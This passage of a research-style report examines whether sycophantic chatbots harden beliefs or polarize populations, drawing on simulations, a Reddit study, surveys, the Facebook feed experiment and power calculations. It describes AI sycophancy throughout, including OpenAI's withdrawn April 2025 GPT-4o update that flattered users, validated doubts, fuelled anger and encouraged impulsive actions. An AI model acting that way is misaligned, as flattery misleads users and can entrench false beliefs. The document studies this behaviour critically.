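The same oracle could also help the truth to spread. In some simulations, only 5 per cent of people had any evidence of the truth. If they trusted that evidence strongly and there was no oracle, they moved towards the truth too quickly for the others to follow. With an oracle that everyone listened to and gave enough weight, the whole community reached the truth. But when everyone had direct evidence, the oracle could slow them down, because they first gathered around the average opinion.

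Rodrigo's oracle doesn't adapt to its users. A sycophantic oracle would always be close enough to its user's opinion for the user to listen, while neighbours who disagreed might not be. This could harden beliefs more effectively than any mechanism in the averaging models, although Rodrigo did not simulate it. There is some reason to think people discount views far from their own, since participants in experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues saw challenging chatbots as highly biased and agreeable ones as unbiased. But chatbots have also persuaded people to doubt conspiracy theories they firmly believed, so people don't always ignore an AI that disagrees.

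Contact with other people helps only if some of them are better informed. *Teacher Knows It Best* combines sycophantic chatbots with social pressure in a model where each person can settle into either the truth or a falsehood. In simulated networks without anyone better informed, the population stayed stuck in the falsehood because everyone was conforming to people who made the same mistake. A small number of well-connected "teachers", who gathered accurate information and ignored social pressure, could lead the others to the truth. If the teachers themselves started with a strong enough belief in the falsehood, a few very well-connected ones who learned quickly worked better than many who learned slowly. These results come from theory and simulation, and the model assumes that people can get stuck in the falsehood.

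### One experiment with people and AI agents

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put real people into a network with AI agents. The network was a grid of 25 positions, each holding a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Supporting statements filled one half of the grid and opposing ones the other. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring statements, picked one and rewrote it.

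The researchers ran the experiment with 200 people, with an equal mix of 100 people and Grok agents, and with Grok agents alone. They scored each statement −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of the scores.

| Network | Runs | Final polarization |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 |
| People and Grok agents | 1 | 0.20 |
| Grok agents only | 21 | 0.36 on average |

Polarization began at almost 1 and fell in all three networks, most of all in the mixed one. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may have bridged the two sides by writing statements that combined their views, but they call their results preliminary. The margin of error for the Grok-only networks implies that individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If networks that include people vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

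The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about beliefs. Participants had to choose the answer that "this group would most likely agree with", not the one they believed. When the researchers told Grok agents to give their own opinion, final polarization averaged 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original instructions. Each person also took only one turn, so nobody had a starting opinion to defend in later rounds. The experiment shows how statements can change as they pass through a network, but it doesn't test whether agreement from a personal chatbot makes people resist their neighbours.

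### Which assumptions matter, and what researchers have measured

| Assumption | Effect in the models | Evidence from people or chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| People hold on to their starting opinion | Disagreement persists | Studies of people support Friedkin and Johnsen's model |
| A personal chatbot adds weight to its user's earlier view | Camps stay further apart | Agreement makes people surer they were right, but no study here measures the weight itself |
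| Chatbots replace conversations with opponents | Camps stay further apart | Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot did not reduce time spent with others |
| People listen only to an AI that is close to their own view | Separate clusters usually survive | Mixed and indirect |
| An AI exerts the same influence on everyone | Opinions converge, possibly on a mistake | Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the slant in AI-edited text, but not its effect on readers |
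| A chatbot supplies information its user lacked | Users adapt faster | Opposing sides made more similar choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot |

The assumptions that produce hardening have the least direct evidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite several studies in which Friedkin and Johnsen's model agreed with experiments on people or with real-world data. Those studies support the general idea of stubbornness, but they don't show that a chatbot increases it. The nearest evidence comes from the research on quarrels, though someone who feels surer after a chatbot's affirmation may still give a neighbour's opinion as much weight as before.

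Researchers can't easily fill this gap by replacing people with language models. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted several mathematical models of opinion change to simulated discussions, including one about vaccines among 60 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. The predictions were accurate only when the equations included an extra term for the language model's own bias. A network of language models might therefore converge because they all share a bias that a human population wouldn't have.

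The missing measurement matters more when people are less stubborn to begin with. In the two-camp example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.12 widens the final gap by 17 per cent, from 0.43 to 0.51. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.52 widens the gap by only about 2 per cent, from 1.43 to 1.46. An effect of agreement too small to notice in any one person could therefore matter on a new question, where people are still open to their neighbours' views, but make almost no difference to an old dispute in which most people have stopped listening.

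## What would show hardening in a population, and what has been seen so far

If chatbots were hardening a society's beliefs, signs of it should appear outside experiments, in what people write, how they answer surveys and how they respond to news. The largest study of this so far examined political comments on Reddit. After ChatGPT's launch, the comments of opposing camps moved slightly further apart and became slightly more polite. But comments are a poor guide to beliefs, and the study's design could have produced some of the divergence.

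### Political comments before and after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues collected 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This should cancel out anything that happens every winter and leave the possible effect of ChatGPT.

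The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with 2021 speeches in the US Congress, where Democrats more often used phrases such as "gun violence" and Republicans phrases such as "illegal immigrants". After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning commenters became 0.003 points more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning commenters about 0.003 points more conservative. These shifts are tiny on a scale two points long, but comments cluster so closely around zero that the researchers estimate the shifts would move the median comment on each side into that side's most extreme 30 per cent.

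The way the researchers sorted authors into camps could have created some of this polarization. They used the average slant of each person's comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the autumn of the comparison year. People whose comments happened to sound unusually liberal that autumn were more likely to be placed in the liberal camp, and would tend to sound more like their usual selves by winter. The camps would therefore seem to converge in the comparison year for purely statistical reasons. A year later, both seasons fell outside the sorting period, so this drift would not occur, and subtracting the comparison year's change would make the difference look like polarization.

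As an invented example, suppose the liberal camp's usual slant is −0.010, but it happened to be −0.013 in the autumn used for sorting. The slant returns to −0.010 that winter, a change of +0.003, and stays there the next winter. By this method, ChatGPT appears to have made the camp 0.003 points more liberal, although nobody's opinions changed.

The shift was about four times as large among less active liberal authors as among active ones, with a similar pattern among conservatives. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because less active authors' writing also moved furthest toward machine-written text. But an average of a few comments is a noisy measure of someone's politics, so the statistical artefact would also be largest in this group. The researchers found no polarization when they repeated the analysis with false launch dates, which helps to rule out other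 causes, such as the midterm elections of November 2022. But this test would not reveal the artefact, which makes the camps appear to converge at the end of 2021. Sorting authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would show how much of the effect remains.

It is also unclear which comments ChatGPT helped to write. Wang and colleagues labelled a comment "LLM-assisted" if it was among the 30 per cent that a detection program rated least likely to be human. On average, the program gave comments only a 28.6 per cent chance of being human, even though ChatGPT existed for just three of the 12 months in the sample. Many of the "LLM-assisted" comments must therefore have been written by people. The researchers argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but a detector that mistakes long or formal writing for machine writing makes systematic errors. This weakens their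 finding, which they attribute to sycophancy, that LLM-assisted replies moved towards the view of the post they answered.

Hostility, measured by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 in both camps. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservatives' hostility fell about as much towards fellow conservatives (0.0058) as towards liberals (0.0055), which looks more like a general rise in politeness than a fall in dislike between the camps. The end of the election campaign might also have calmed people down.

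Even if both trends are real, they only show changes in text. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a reply may post a more partisan comment than they would have written alone, even if their views haven't changed. Wang and colleagues say that their results concern the content people expressed and not people's underlying beliefs.

### What surveys and chat records add

No survey or panel study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have linked chatbot use to people's certainty or to polarization. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 about their AI use and how they expect AI to affect society, but their expectations can't show what its effects are. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, examined how AI use relates to mental health in a survey covering all 50 states. Researchers could easily add questions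 about certainty to such a survey. The answers would show whether heavy users are surer of their opinions, but not whether chatbots made them so.

One experiment with a follow-up provides evidence against hardening. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which had instructions to strengthen their political views, weaken them, or discuss something non-political. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, with no evidence of strengthening, and the effects lasted up to 21 days. Because the experiment found no strengthening, its follow-up can't show how long hardening would last. The result conflicts with the gun-control experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which an agreeable chatbot made people more certain.

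*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports another set of experiments, with 2,858 people, in which talking to an AI increased belief in true political information, and reduced belief in false information, as much as searching the internet did. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots will leave opposing camps without shared facts. The same researchers estimate that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

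Chat records show how people use chatbots for politics, which OpenAI's published categories do not. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. Most of these users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion, so a sycophantic chatbot would have had little to agree with. However, these users had agreed to share their data, tested models on a comparison site or published their chats, so they may not represent users in general.

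Zu also found that after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election, American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while those of users elsewhere did not. A researcher with only the American messages might have mistaken the effect of the election for the effect of talking to chatbots.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a different kind of hardening, in which a population converges on the same ideas. They suspected a feedback loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and each side wrongly treats the other's repetition as independent evidence. To test this, they analysed a year of conversations from WildChat, one of the collections that Zu used. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, kept the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality,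 politics or religion, and measured how diverse these were.

The trend in diversity turned downward each of the three times WildChat switched to a newer version of GPT. Over the whole period, though, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users across the switches, the drop in their main measure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They describe the evidence as early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occur. People may also ask about a narrower range of subjects without changing their opinions on any of them.

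### Why a rise in polarization would not settle the matter

If polls showed the public becoming more polarized every year from 2023 onward, chatbots might have contributed. But people were blaming polarization on other causes, especially social media, years before ChatGPT existed. Social media was also changing. Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month before ChatGPT's launch, so any trend that begins around then has at least two possible explanations.

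Comparing chatbot users with non-users doesn't solve the problem either, because the groups may have differed from the start. For example, people with strong opinions might seek out a chatbot that agrees with them.

A better approach would be to test whether polarization changes when chatbots become more or less sycophantic. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models' sycophancy after 2024, so researchers would have to compare products that differ in sycophancy or study sudden changes to a single product.

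Falling polarization would not clear chatbots of blame either, since opposing camps, like those in the two-camp model, might have converged faster without them.

### A warning from Facebook

The case against social media once looked much like the current case against chatbots. In surveys, people with polarized attitudes reported reading more news from their own side, and brief experiments showed that like-minded information could polarize people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) then tested the idea on Facebook itself in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The project included researchers from Facebook's parent company, Meta.

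For three months around the 2020 presidential election, researchers reduced the amount of content from like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of randomly chosen users. The final sample, including the control group, was 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of what the control group saw (about 143 items a day) and 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw (about 92 items a day). The treated group saw somewhat more from the other side, but the biggest increase was in content from sources that leaned neither way.

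The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, affective polarization and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more in either direction. They also found no significant effects in the subgroups they had planned to examine.

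This result shows that a large change in what people see every day can leave their attitudes almost unchanged, which is some reason to doubt that agreeable chatbots will polarize a society. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Facebook supplies only a small part of most people's information and political content is a small part of Facebook. Civic content made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, not far from the 3.9 per cent of chatbot conversations that Zu classified as political.

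However, the experiment reduced like-minded content, partly for ethical reasons, and increasing it might have a stronger effect. It also could not undo years of earlier use, and it changed the feeds of scattered individuals while leaving most of their friends' feeds alone. A chatbot also differs from a feed in that it responds directly to the user's own argument. An average effect of 0.01 standard deviations, like the one in the build-up calculation, is far too small for this experiment to rule out.

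### How many people a study needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. For two equal groups, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

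Asking people the same questions before the study starts lets researchers allow for existing differences, which reduces the number of participants needed. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between answers before and after, that number falls by 64 per cent.

| Difference to detect (SD) | People per group | People per group with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 142 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 2,258 |
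| 0.01 | 156,800 | 56,448 |

Some people will also drop out. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot experiment, 1,627 of the 1,983 people who took the first survey completed the second. With similar losses, researchers would have to recruit about 478 people per group to finish with 392.

A study can easily be too small to detect hardening. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people. If they were divided into three groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences no smaller than about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations without adjusting for participants' earlier answers. The experiment is also meant to test whether AI moves people's politics to the left or right, and measuring the average shift would miss people on the left and right moving further apart.

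National polls are also too small to detect the average rise in the build-up calculation. Two separate surveys the size of Pew's could reliably detect only a change of about 0.055 standard deviations or larger, which is more than five times that rise. Weighting the answers to match the population makes small changes even harder to detect, so researchers would do better to study heavy users directly.

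### Designs that could identify an effect

The most direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable, a neutral or an ordinary chatbot for several months. The three-week experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues shows that this is feasible. In a longer version, people would ask their own political questions, the chatbot's memory would stay on, and everyone would see the same evidence at the end so that researchers could measure their update ratios.

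Giving people a flattering chatbot for six months might be unethical. Researchers could instead make some people's chatbots less agreeable, much as Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let outside researchers run such an experiment on the products people already use.

Alternatively, researchers could pay randomly chosen people to use a chatbot more, or to stop. This would test the third premise of the argument, because people who stopped would do whatever they would have done without a chatbot. But many people would ignore the offer. If only one person in four changed their behaviour, the average difference between the groups would be a quarter as large, and the study would need 16 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then take about 100,000 people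 per group.

To measure what happens when people influence one another, which neither design captures, researchers would have to assign whole communities to each group. Residents of the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional resident adds less information than someone from another town would. With 100 participants per town and a modest correlation of 0.02 between them, the study would need roughly three times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 187 towns in each group.

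A cheaper option is to survey the same people repeatedly and ask them to donate their chat histories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their own data under European privacy law, passed it to researchers and completed a survey. With donated chats, researchers could see which subjects each person discussed and how often the chatbot agreed. But people willing to hand over their conversations may be unusual. The sample is also small: comparing the heavier-using half of 300 people with the lighter-using half would reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more.

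Sudden changes to a model can serve as natural experiments, because users don't choose when they happen. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) looked at a forum for people with AI companions and tested whether the mood and topics of its posts changed abruptly, or began to follow a different trend, when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The same method would work for political certainty if someone were already measuring it regularly.

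According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained after the GPT-5 release that the new model lacked GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Researchers could compare free users, who had lost GPT-4o, with paying users, who could return to it. The comparison would be imperfect, since the users most attached to GPT-4o were probably the most likely to pay.

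A change to xAI's Grok may be more informative. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 3 adapted its answers about abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. If agreement hardens beliefs, liberal users should have become more responsive to evidence, relative to conservative users, after the switch to Grok 4.3. Comparing the two groups would account for events that affected both equally, but not for events that affected only one.

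### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known sudden change in sycophancy is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

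Before the launch, the new model's results on the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update then went out quickly:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
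|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | Late at night, OpenAI changes the model's instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI begins to restore the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users have the earlier version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

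The episode was too short to show whether sycophancy hardens beliefs. Most users had the full version for about three days, in which someone who has two political conversations a month would have had 0.2 on average. If each conversation moved their opinion outward by 0.05 standard deviations, as in the build-up calculation, the average shift among such users would be 0.01 standard deviations. If they made up 5 per cent of adults, the average shift across all adults would be 0.0005 standard deviations, and a study would need about 63 million people per group to detect it.

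Nearly everyone also received the update at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group within ChatGPT. The trial before the launch could have been more useful, because OpenAI gave the new model to only a small number of users while others kept the old one. If the company chose those users at random, it had part of what a proper experiment needs. But OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and usage, and does not mention asking people what they believed. A few questions about how certain users were of their beliefs, repeated a month later, would have made the trial far more informative.

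Researchers can still use the update to measure how quickly users notice a change in sycophancy, or whether users state their opinions more often when a chatbot praises them. Both effects could appear within days.

### Findings that would count for and against hardening

These findings would be the most informative:

| What researchers measure | Result that supports hardening | Result that counts against it |
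|---|---|---|
| Update ratio after everyone sees the same evidence | Lower among people randomly assigned to a more agreeable chatbot, especially for unwelcome evidence | No difference, in a study large enough to detect a small one |
| Amount of use | The more agreeable conversations people are randomly encouraged to have, the lower their ratio | No relation, or a higher ratio with more use |
| Subjects discussed | The ratio falls mainly on subjects people raised with the chatbot | It falls equally on subjects they never raised |
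| A change to a less agreeable model | Users' ratios recover or stop falling, while those of other models' users do not | Users of all models change alike |
| Beliefs about checkable facts | Camps stay further apart after seeing the same evidence than they would without chatbots | Camps converge at least as quickly |

The first finding would be the most convincing, because random assignment keeps different kinds of people from choosing different chatbots. If people choose how much to use a chatbot, heavy users could be more stubborn because stubborn people enjoy agreement. The link would be better evidence of hardening if it appeared only on subjects people had discussed with the chatbot, since a naturally stubborn person should resist evidence on other subjects too.

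Some results would be ambiguous. An agreeable chatbot might make people overconfident in general, which would lower their ratios even on subjects they had never mentioned to it. If an effect is permanent, it would not reverse after a model changes, so researchers should look for a ratio that stops falling rather than one that recovers.

A statistically nonsignificant result counts against hardening only if the study was precise. An experiment with 392 people per group could easily miss an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. To conclude that an effect is too small to matter, researchers would have to decide beforehand the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the margin of error excludes an effect that large.

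### Who holds the data

AI companies hold most of the data that these tests require. They know which version of a model each person used, what that person discussed and how the chatbot replied, and they can assign versions at random. They don't usually know how their users respond to evidence, but they can ask. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers offered ChatGPT users a short pop-up survey, linked the answers to each person's account and compared them with automated labels of that person's conversations. The questions were about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, but companies could use the same system to ask how likely people think a disputed claim is to be true, then ask again after showing them evidence.

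The Facebook project is an example of how outside researchers can get access to a company's data. The academic researchers registered their analysis plan before they had the data, took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the text. Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to run randomized tests over long periods.

University researchers and polling organisations can measure beliefs but rarely see the conversations. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle politics, calls for long-term monitoring of models and large studies of how people use them, and warns that the cost may require institutions to work together. Users are another source of conversations, at least in Europe, where they have a legal right to their own chat histories.

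According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, outsiders can no longer send questions to Grok 3, so they can't test how it treated users on other subjects. To learn from the next sudden change in a popular chatbot, researchers would need to start recording its replies and surveying its users beforehand.
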